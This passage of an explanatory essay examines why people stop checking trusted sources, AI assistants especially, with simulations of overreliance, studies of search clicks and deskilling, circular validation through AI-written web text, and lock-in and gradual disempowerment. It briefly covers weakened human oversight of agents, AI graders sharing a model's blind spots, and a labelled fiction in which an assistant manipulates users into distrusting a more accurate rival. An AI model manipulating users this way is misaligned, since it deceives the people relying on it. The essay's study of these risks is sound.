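A single student who insisted that the figure was 0.3 kept the rest of a trusting class wavering between 0.3 and 0.8 indefinitely, even in a class of 1,000. In DeGroot's model, everyone eventually adopts the view of a source who ignores the others, but here new marks kept pulling students back towards the truth. A student who insisted on the correct figure helped the others settle. With one student using the tool, non-users typically settled after about 43 assignments instead of 2,300.

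Bu and colleagues also added a teacher to a simulated class of 100, in which trust and distrust were mixed and only one student used the tool. Everyone trusted the teacher, and when the teacher insisted on 0.3, 40% of the students ended up near that figure, compared with 9% without the teacher. This result comes from a single class, and its students couldn't stop trusting a teacher who was wrong or start using the tool to check for themselves.

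## Why people stop checking a source they trust

The students who used the AI tool in the last section's simulation got a mark for every assignment, so they received evidence about the tool without looking for it. Most people have to look for such evidence, which takes time, and the more they trust a source, the less they expect to gain from checking it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if the expected loss from the errors it would catch exceeds its cost. Let *T* be a user's trust, so that she expects an error with probability 1 − *T*. If an undetected error costs her *L*, and a check costs *c* and catches a share *e* of errors, she should check when

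(1 − *T*)*eL* > *c*

Suppose a two-minute check always catches an error that would otherwise waste an hour of a reader's time. Checking saves her time on average if her trust in the source, meaning how probable she thinks it is that the source is right, is below 0.967. If the error would waste only ten minutes, her trust must be below 0.80. A reader whose trust is 0.90 therefore has reason to check when an error would waste an hour, as with a figure for her tax return, but not when it would waste ten minutes, as with the name of an actor.

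By the same rule, people should check less when a source improves. If a source is right 90% of the time and each error wastes an hour, an unchecked answer wastes six minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If the source improves to 98%, the average loss falls to 1.2 minutes, and a check takes more time than it saves. A drop in checking is therefore not in itself a sign of misplaced trust.

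However, the rule counts only the value of a check for the present answer. The user also learns about the source by checking, as she would by exploring. If the source later slipped back to 90%, she would again lose six minutes per answer, and she might not find out because she had stopped checking.

### How hidden errors sustain trust

If a person checks a random sample of a source's answers and draws no conclusions from the rest, her trust will still be right on average, though it will adjust more slowly than if she checked every answer. But her trust can become too high if she counts unchecked answers as correct because nothing seemed to go wrong.

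Suppose a source is right 80% of the time. A reader begins by checking every answer, and her trust settles at 0.80. She then checks in proportion to her doubts, so she checks half of the answers when her trust is 0.80 and a quarter when it is 0.90. Checking half of the answers shows her only half of the errors. Because she counts unchecked answers as correct, the source now seems to be wrong 10% of the time, and her trust rises to 0.90. She cuts her checks to a quarter, finds errors in 5% of all answers, and her trust rises to 0.95. Each cut hides more errors, and the resulting rise in trust seems to justify the next cut, until she checks almost nothing.

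With these numbers, the same thing would happen with any source that is right more than 60% of the time. A worse source would make so many visible errors that she would keep checking everything. People also discover some errors without checking, as when a driver finds that the road is closed, and these errors slow or stop the loop.

A user who overrates a source keeps consulting it, but she discovers her mistake only if she can see its errors. If an error loses her an hour and a check takes two minutes, a user who starts with a uniform prior and follows the checking rule exactly will stop checking once the source's first 28 answers have all been correct. Her trust then stays at 0.97 however many more answers she uses. A source that is right only 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting its first 28 answers right.

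### A simulated population that stops checking

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), Ahana Biswas simulated 400 people who learn about an AI assistant and watch each other use it. In each of 100 rounds, everyone gets a task and can answer it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. The AI's answer earns 1 point if it is correct, ½ if it is partly correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

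Each person keeps a tally of correct, partly correct and wrong answers, much like the tally of right and wrong answers in the Bayesian benchmark. Someone who expects the AI to be correct 60% of the time, partly correct 20% and wrong 20% has trust of 0.7. She learns the true outcome only when she checks. If she accepts an answer unchecked, she adds a smaller amount to her tally and tends to record the outcome as better than it was.

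She then compares the points she expects from each option, less the effort. Let *P* and *W* be her probabilities that the AI is partly correct or wrong. Checking beats accepting by

½*mP* + *eqW* − *c*

where *m* is how much of the missing half point she can recover from a partly correct answer, *e* is her chance of noticing a wrong answer, *q* is her chance of then getting it right herself, and *c* is the cost of checking. With *P* = *W* = 0.2, *m* = 0.5, *e* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, checking gains her 0.11 points. If it costs 0.10, she should check, but only just.

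People in the model choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(θ*U*), where *U* is the option's value and θ is how strongly people favor the better option. Biswas set θ to 10, so when the value of checking is 0.01 higher than that of accepting, people are only 1.1 times as likely to check as to accept.

In the model, social proof is a bonus for accepting answers unchecked. The bonus is a number *s* multiplied by the share of a person's contacts who accepted answers unchecked in the previous round, with influential contacts counting for more. If *s* is 0.3 and all her contacts did so, the person in the example becomes 18 times as likely to accept an answer as to check it, even though her trust in the AI hasn't changed.

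### What the simulations found

In the main comparison, which used a poor AI and hard tasks, Biswas measured overreliance as the average number of points by which answers accepted unchecked fell short of being correct. Without social proof, overreliance was 0.30 to 0.31, whether people's contacts were random or centred on a few well-connected hubs, and whether or not people counted the same source more than once. With social proof, it rose to about 0.51 in all these networks, and people checked the AI on less than 1% of tasks, down from 29%.

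Connections alone did not make people more trusting on average. People were sharing experiences of the same AI, so good and bad luck averaged out and they came to agree more closely. The best-connected people had more influence when people passed on their opinions instead of their experiences. If the best-connected people started out sceptical, average trust ended at 0.46 instead of 0.53, and overreliance fell from 0.30 to 0.27. If they started out trusting, average trust rose slightly and behaviour hardly changed.

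Hidden errors alone had a modest effect. Trust in a poor AI ended at 0.53 when people didn't observe its performance through checks and at 0.50 when they did. Checking collapsed mostly because of social proof.

Biswas also analysed a simplified version in which people either accept answers unchecked or are careful. If being careful has an advantage of *c* before social proof, the share *u* who accept unchecked settles where

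*u* = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(*su* − *c*)))

The right-hand side rises with *u*, with a slope of at most θ*s*/4. Two stable outcomes are possible only if that slope can exceed 1, which requires θ*s* > 4. For example, with θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the share settles at either 7% or 93%, depending on where it starts. With the same θ and *s*, there would be only one stable outcome if *c* were below about 0.26 or above about 0.34.

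The full simulations did not produce two stable outcomes. Populations that started with high trust and those that started with low trust reached the same outcome at every level of social proof, even with θ raised to 30. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance, and the changing value of being careful. Two stable outcomes would have produced hysteresis, meaning that a population that had stopped checking could stay that way even after the conditions that once supported checking returned. Instead, checking declined smoothly as social proof grew stronger, which would make the decline harder to notice in practice but, in this model at least, easier to reverse.

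Biswas then tried three remedies in a population with *s* = 0.3. Regret is the average value people lose by not choosing their best option:

| Condition | Tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| People also see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by three-quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks easier did little because it didn't weaken social proof. Regret rose slightly, perhaps because people were passing up checks that had become more worthwhile. The striking result for visible checking depends on assuming that its influence has a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of social proof. At lower strengths, the recovery was only partial.

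### What a model with chosen parameters can establish

Biswas chose these parameters to explore how the mechanism works, not to match data. Since a correct answer is worth one point, *s* = 0.3 means that seeing all your contacts skip their checks is as persuasive as a 0.3-point rise in the AI's expected score. Real social pressure may be much weaker. The model also rewards people for not checking when others don't, so it is unsurprising that they check less.

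The less obvious but more useful results are that a population can share its experiences widely without becoming more reliant on the source, and that making checks easier may not be enough where hardly anyone checks. Biswas presents these as hypotheses, which an experiment could test by varying whether workers see their colleagues checking.

Measured overreliance can be above zero even when accepting an AI's answers is the best choice. For example, it would be 0.15 for an AI that is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, if checking isn't worth the effort. Conversely, regret was highest for a good AI on hard tasks, even though overreliance was only 0.12. In that setting, people relied on their own judgement in fewer than 5% of the cases where that would have been better.

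### How often people open the sources behind an answer

Browsing records offer a rough measure of checking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary usually placed above the results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

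The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query, but questions that trigger a summary may differ in other ways from those that don't, so their data can't show what caused the gap. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of the summaries with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Their browser extension hid the summaries from 374 randomly chosen people for two weeks, while 396 others saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% when the summary was hidden. On other searches, the two groups behaved much the same.

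People without the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen later reported that the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and that people who clicked spent the same amount of time on the websites in both groups.

Most people click on a search result to find an answer, not to verify one, so a person who doesn't click hasn't always skipped a check. But a reader who opens two or three pages may happen to notice that they disagree with each other or with the summary. AI summaries remove many of these accidental checks because people open fewer pages.

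People may also click out of interest rather than doubt. In logs from the AI research tool Asta, the click rate was 5.5% on reports an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% on those it rated low quality, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). If researchers clicked mainly to check suspicious claims, the low-quality reports should have had the higher click rate.

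Even people asked to judge accuracy may leave the sources unopened. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, at rates of only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. They were still satisfied with most of the chatbots. With so few students, these percentages are only a rough guide.

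In surveys, people report checking sources more often than this. According to Press Gazette, 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) gives the figure as 4% of everyone surveyed, since only 9% use chatbots for news. People who click through from chatbots are more likely to say they want to verify the news than those who click through from search engines or social media. The institute cautions that people may misremember their habits or give the answer that sounds better.

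### Checking AI at work

TechInformed reports that in a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* lists this among the risks for employers. But the percentage doesn't show how often people skipped the check or how much was at stake, and some of them were right to skip it under the checking rule.

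People may also question a source less when its output looks finished. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, examined 9,830 conversations for its AI Fluency Index. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code. But users may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation.

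A fall in one kind of checking can be misleading, because people may still be checking in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

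Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Under the checking rule, people should check a source less when it has improved, as the staff did. These figures don't measure how many of the remaining errors the staff would have caught.

Asking people to approve every step does not guarantee that they will scrutinize each one, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), written to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review, reports that paid testers caught fewer planted errors as their sessions grew longer.

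### Whether reliance weakens the ability to check

Catching errors takes skill, and losing that skill lowers *e* in the checking rule. In the example of the hour-long error, a user who catches every error should check until her trust reaches 0.967, but if she catches only one in five, she should stop at 0.83. Losing skill therefore gives her a good reason to check less, and she may then get less practice. Weaker judgement also increases the advantage of sources that share her bias, as the theory of biased readers showed.

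The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A team including Michael Bretthauer and Yuichi Mori studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres who had colonoscopies without AI in the three months before or after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it, according to the summary in Human-AI Coevolution. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected only a small effect.

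*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the criticisms. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, though they probably would have if the doctors had lost skill. The doctors may simply have looked less carefully, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas.

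Patients can benefit from AI even if doctors' unaided skill declines. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system. The study compared 269 doctors at facilities with an AI device to 547 at facilities without one, and found that the device raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Lost skill would matter most when the device was unavailable, or when it missed a growth the doctor would once have seen.

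Experiments on learning show a similar pattern over shorter periods. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people who solved logic puzzles, were given access to a simulated AI assistant, and then lost it. Making help cheaper led people to ask for it more, and those who asked did worse after losing the assistant. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning people still did for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

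*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes an OECD review, which reports that in several studies people performed better while they had generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, after losing it. These studies concern learning new skills, which may be a different process from losing a skill built up over thousands of colonoscopies.

Surveys of people's confidence are even weaker evidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that confidence in verifying answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%, which it interprets as a loss of skill. But the survey didn't test whether people had become worse at finding errors, and some may have become more realistic about an ability they had always overrated.

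*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could distinguish lost skill from changes in effort, changes in cases and general trends. Every team in an organization would receive an AI checking tool, at different times and in random order, so that researchers could compare teams that had used it for different lengths of time. The researchers would measure everyone's skill beforehand, keep the test cases comparable, and plant errors where the correct answers were not otherwise available. They would also randomly assign extra training to see whether it could replace the practice people lose. If a modest amount were enough, people could rely heavily on a source without losing the ability to check it.

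## When a source shapes the records used to check it

Even a skilled, patient reader who checks every answer can go wrong if her reference took its answer from the source she is checking. She is then partly comparing the source with itself, a mistake known as circular validation.

### When the checker has copied

A reader asks a source a yes-or-no question and compares its answer with that of a second source, the checker, which is right 80% of the time. If the checker works independently, it agrees with a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the source is right by 4. If the reader was 80% sure of the answer, she can now be 94% sure.

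Now let the checker copy the source half the time and work independently otherwise. It agrees with a correct answer with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

and with a wrong one with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Agreement now multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the reader should be 86% sure. If five independent checkers all agree with the source, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1,024. If each copies the source half the time, it multiplies them by only about 8, and if they always copy, it doesn't change the odds.

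Disagreements happen less often, but each one still divides the odds by 4, because the two answers can differ only when the checker has worked independently.

Over many questions, copying can make a poor source look excellent. If the checker copies the source on half the questions, the two will agree on 78% of them even when the source is right only 60% of the time. A reader who thinks the checker is independent expects a perfect source to agree with it on 80%, so she concludes that this source is right about 97% of the time.

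### How a hoax acquired its references

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022) describes how a false claim on Wikipedia lasted for ten years. On 6 February 2012, a student named Alex edited the article on the toaster to say that his friend Alan MacMasters had invented it in Edinburgh in 1893. The *Daily Mirror* soon repeated the claim. In February 2013, Alex created an article about the supposed inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian.

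Over the years he added more made-up details. He told the BBC that when the media picked these up, "I would cite them, and they would become fact." More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the toaster's inventor. A reader who consulted all of them would have found that they agreed, but their agreement wasn't evidence for the claim because they all traced back to the same edit.

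In July 2022, a 15-year-old boy posted on an internet forum that the photograph looked edited. Wikipedia's editors heard about his post and nominated the article for deletion in less than 24 hours. Within a week they had labelled it a hoax, and in September they redirected it to a page about hoaxes. The boy succeeded by looking closely at the photograph, whereas comparing references would have misled him.

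### AI-written text in the records

The toaster hoax depended on people copying by hand, whereas AI models can cheaply add large amounts of text to the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two programs that detect AI writing and corrected for the programs' errors, partly by testing them on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. They estimated that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that an AI model had written or edited. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

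The share was lower on prominent sites. It was 11.6% on the sites best connected by links, such as the Internet Archive's and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses. Government and university sites also had less AI text than commercial ones. A reader who checks an AI assistant's answer against a well-known institution's site is therefore less likely to be reading AI text than one who picks a page at random. But developers also train new models on pages from across the web, so obscure pages can still influence the assistant.

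The share of AI-written text is only a rough guide to how often a check is circular. AI-written text can contain correct facts that came from a person, as when a baker asks a chatbot to polish the page with her opening hours. A journalist can also repeat an assistant's mistake in his own words, which no detector of AI text would catch.

Automated writing in reference works is older than chatbots. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated content on Wikipedia, software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Much of this software may simply turn databases into sentences, as Wikipedia's first bot did with the US census. Two such articles may draw on the same database, so comparing them may not provide an independent check.

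Many people check an AI assistant's answer by opening the pages it cites, but some of those pages are AI-written too. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found a higher share among ChatGPT's references, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. But they used a different detector, counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-generated, and mostly asked for comparisons of things like products and restaurants, which companies have good reason to publish AI-written articles about.

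### Whether AI models favour their own writing

Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, also simulated what happens when an AI model's web search finds articles based on its own earlier answers. They started with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited for a question. In one version, a model answered the question ten times using those pages, then expanded one of its answers into an article. The researchers replaced one of the original pages with that article and repeated the process.

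When the researchers asked who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, the first ten answers named different people. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Across 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with essentially the same answer every time. Answers didn't converge like this when the researchers added no self-written articles.

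Nine repetitions of the Twitch question settled on nine different sets of names. As with the two identical newspapers in the Pólya urn, early luck decided the outcome. But these experiments measured variety, not accuracy, because Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one correct answer. The simulations also added no new human-written pages, so the effect is probably slower in reality.

The models also cited their own articles more often than the original pages, including original pages that were AI-written. This remained true after the researchers controlled for quality, and they attribute it to self-bias, a model's preference for its own answers and style, which Panickssery and colleagues studied earlier. However, each self-written article was an expanded answer to the exact question, so it may have deserved more citations than a page on a broader subject, and the quality scores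 may not have fully captured this advantage.

The scores came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models in the experiments. If it overrated its own articles, controlling for its scores would have hidden some of the bias. The same problem can arise when researchers use one AI model to grade another. A grader that shares the other model's training data will also share some of its mistakes and fail to catch them, so its approval is weak evidence. Any problems it does flag are still worth investigating.

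### When people and an AI count the same evidence twice

An AI model can also learn its users' beliefs and repeat them back as if they were new information. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled one AI and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking new, independent measurements and combines them with the AI's latest estimate, which she treats as separate evidence. But the AI derived that estimate from people's stated beliefs, including hers, so she counts her own earlier measurements again. The AI then trains on her updated belief, and the cycle repeats.

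Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated evidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means taking it at face value. A measurement returns from the AI to each of the *N* − 1 people with a weight of λ₁λ₂. After one round trip, the echo's total weight is therefore

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

times that of the original measurement. If this is more than 1, the echo grows with every trip and new measurements can't catch up. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is then certain not to settle on the truth. If it is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach it.

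With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, each trip multiplies the echo by 4, so five trips multiply it by more than a thousand. With both weights at 0.05, each trip shrinks the echo to a quarter of its size, and all the echoes together add a third to the weight of the original measurement.

A group that misses the truth in this model may still come close. In the case with weights of 0.2, the final estimate is mostly an average of the first few measurements by 100 people. If a single measurement is typically off by 20, the group's estimate is typically off by only 1 or 2. The more serious harm is that people become more and more certain of this early estimate, so better measurements later hardly change it.

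The condition would be easy to meet if the AI summed everyone's evidence without allowing for the size of the group, because even tiny weights add up across millions of users. If it averaged their evidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would occur only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that people gave the AI's estimate more weight than its stated precision justified. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each source less as the group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and anything an AI learns independently of people, would work against lock-in.

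They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarized everyone's opinions and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Since one model played every part and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, the convergence may reflect the model more than how people behave. The simulated people also never saw new evidence.

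Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT's models on another website. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version. On their main measure, which covered moral, political and religious ideas, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Other measures gave less consistent results. Over the whole period, the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two declines were statistically significant.

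Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. People may have used a new version of the chatbot for different tasks, and what they type into it is a poor record of what they believe. Variety also falls when people learn the right answer, so a drop doesn't show that anyone has become more mistaken.

### An AI that trains on beliefs it has shaped

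The people in that model learn only from their own measurements and the AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added an AI to the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to. Everyone starts with one independent, unbiased estimate and gets no further information. The AI first trains on those original estimates. After that, its answer *a* and each person's belief *pᵢ* change as follows:

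*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ)*m*(*t*)

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ)*nᵢ*(*t*) + βᵢ*a*(*t*)

Here *m* is the average belief in the AI's training data, where some people's beliefs may count more than others'. The AI keeps a share ρ of its old answer at each update, so a low ρ means fast retraining. For person *i*, *nᵢ* is the average belief of the people she listens to, and βᵢ is the weight she gives the AI.

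Everyone eventually agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between this consensus and the simple average of all the original estimates, which makes the best use of the available information. The AI improves learning if it narrows the gap.

Consider a majority group twice the size of a minority group, in which any two members of the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The majority should have two-thirds of the influence on the consensus. Without an AI it has 78%, because its members have more contacts. The developer can try to correct this by choosing how much of the training weight goes to the majority's beliefs, but doesn't know which group will rely on the AI more. Applying the model's equations to two cases gives the range of majority weights that would improve learning:

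| Weight people give the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority 0.9, majority 0.1 | 24% to 54% | 45% to 72% |
| Majority 0.9, minority 0.1 | 67% to 88% | 58% to 81% |

With fast retraining, no choice works in both cases, but with slow retraining any choice from 58% to 72% does. Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They called an improvement robust if it holds whatever weight each group gives the AI and across a range of segregation levels. If ρ is below a threshold, essentially no training weights produce a robust improvement, and above it some do.

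An AI that retrains quickly soon loses the original estimates and learns instead from beliefs that already reflect people's conversations and its own past answers. The right correction then depends on who has been listening to it. An AI that retrains slowly keeps most of what it learned before it influenced anyone. As retraining slows and ρ approaches 1, the majority's influence on the consensus approaches its training weight, so the developer only has to match that weight to the majority's share of the population.

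Slow retraining has no downside in this model because nobody learns anything new after the start. A real AI that rarely retrained would miss recent discoveries. The result therefore supports training on information that the AI hasn't influenced more than it supports retraining less often. The people in the model also never change how much they rely on the AI, even if it misleads them. Acemoglu and colleagues leave that kind of learning to future work.

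### Why local aggregators do better in the model

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared this global AI with local aggregators, such as a town newspaper or an AI trained on one community's knowledge. Their comparison involves two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each local aggregator covers one topic and trains only on the beliefs of the group with first-hand information about it. That group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does.

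Suppose the truth is 1 on both topics, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. In the example above, the consensus without AI is 0.78 on the majority's topic and 0.22 on the minority's. A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so the two figures still add up to 1 and one can rise only if the other falls. With local aggregators, both figures can rise. If ρ is 0.5, and each aggregator gets a weight of 0.5 from the informed group and 0.2 from the other, the consensus reaches 0.95 and 0.80.

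In the general model, local aggregators improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one. But much of this advantage comes from the model's assumptions. The model treats an uninformed person's 0 as a real estimate. If uninformed people instead adopted the first opinion they heard, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model, they would dilute the informed group's knowledge much less. The model also doesn't let the global AI give more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on crops, which a large language model might learn to do. Finally, it assumes that local aggregators always train on the right people, but the editors of a real town newspaper may not know who those people are.

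### What limits the loop

Physical measurements can break the loop because a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what anyone has written. In Qiu and colleagues' model, each person's own measurements still average out to the truth after the group has locked in, but people go wrong by mixing them with the AI's estimate. Someone who kept a separate log of their measurements would eventually see that its average differed from the AI's estimate.

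A dated archive helps because its records can't have been copied from a claim made later. No book printed before February 2012 could have taken the toaster story from Alex's edit. Curators and collectors told the BBC that Frank Shailor submitted the first patent for a commercially successful toaster in 1909, on behalf of General Electric. However, an archive can't settle questions about events after its date, and the date on a web page may be wrong, a problem that provenance records are meant to address.

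Outcomes that no source controls are the strongest check. Suppose the source that was right 60% of the time, but looked 97% accurate because of copying, makes ten predictions whose outcomes everyone can see. It will typically get about four wrong. A source that was really 97% accurate would get four or more wrong less than once in 4,000 times, so ten such outcomes can overturn a conclusion based on hundreds of checks against records the source shaped.

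A dominant source can influence some of the outcomes it predicts. If most depositors trust a forecast that their bank will fail, they may cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

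## Whether reliance on AI assistants could become locked in

If people rarely check a source, and the source shapes the records they would check it against, a better rival will struggle to replace it. Some writers fear that AI assistants could reach this position. They argue that people who consult an assistant first on most questions would seldom see independent outcomes that show which answers were wrong. These people would also stop practising their own research skills, schools and offices would build their routines around the assistant, and older sources would lose the readers who paid for them. If a more accurate rival then appeared, few people could tell that it was better, and those who could might find it too hard to switch.

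People could become locked in to one company's assistant, to AI assistants in general, or to one set of views. People who can easily switch from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini are not locked in to either company's assistant, but they may still be unable to manage without an assistant, and both assistants may give them the same wrong answers.

### Versions of the argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider AI as a class. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and thought, and that AI could remove that need. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide faster. Once employers and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train anyone in it, which makes the takeover more necessary. People who avoid AI are also at a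 growing disadvantage, like someone who refuses to hire a lawyer for a court case. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

People could lose the ability to do without AI assistants even if they judged the assistants' accuracy correctly and the assistants were the best source on every question. Better checking would therefore not be enough to prevent lock-in. This account does assume that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

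*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is a short piece that Gooen labels speculative fiction. By 2028, each political camp has its own AI assistant. Evaluations show that another assistant, popular with a few academics and hedge funds, is the most accurate. But it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and one of the partisan assistants has become very good at making its users distrust the more accurate one.

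People in Gooen's story then bet against each other through their assistants. The accurate assistant wins at first, but its advantage shrinks as all the assistants come to agree on precise, near-term facts. The losing assistants develop worldviews that are very hard to test or in which the bets don't matter. They compete for the people who are still undecided, until most people are committed to an assistant and its views. The population splits into camps, whereas Qiu and colleagues expect the loop between AI training and human belief to lead everyone towards the same false beliefs.

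Two other papers discuss dependence on one company. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that an assistant's memory of its user creates stronger lock-in than any earlier software did. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that someone who switches gives up an assistant that knows her history and must explain her preferences again. An assistant becomes more useful to a person the more she uses it, which is a personal form of increasing returns. Neither paper measures how many people stay for this reason.

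### How long it takes to notice a better assistant

Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 85%. A user wants to tell them apart by the usual statistical standard. This allows a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally accurate assistants, and requires an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The number of checked answers she needs from each is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

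The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle term measures how much luck affects each assistant's record. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference in accuracy, small differences take far longer to detect than large ones.

If she checks one answer in twenty, she needs about 13,600 answers from each assistant. At ten questions a day, split equally between them, that takes more than seven years. Developers replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic released three new Claude models between 22 September and 7 October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's report.

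| Accuracy of the two assistants | Checked answers needed from each | Answers used, if she checks one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 30 | 600 |
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 13,600 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,300 | 46,000 |

Users quickly notice when one assistant is much worse than another. As assistants improve, the remaining differences become harder to see, even when one makes twice as many errors as the other, and they matter less for any single answer.

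The usual standard is stricter than most people need. Someone who checked 100 answers from each assistant and chose the one with the better record would pick the more accurate one about 83% of the time. But if she asked ten questions a day and checked one answer in twenty, those checks would take her just over a year.

She could learn much faster by asking both assistants the same questions. On yes-or-no questions, she would need to look up the answer only when they disagreed. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 22% of questions, and she would learn as much from about 150 checks as from the 1,360 in the original test. But this works only if she already uses both assistants and has somewhere else to look up the answers.

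### How much people use and trust assistants

AI assistants are not yet most people's first source. In February 2026, about half of American adults told Gottfried and colleagues they never used chatbots. Roughly seven in ten of these non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

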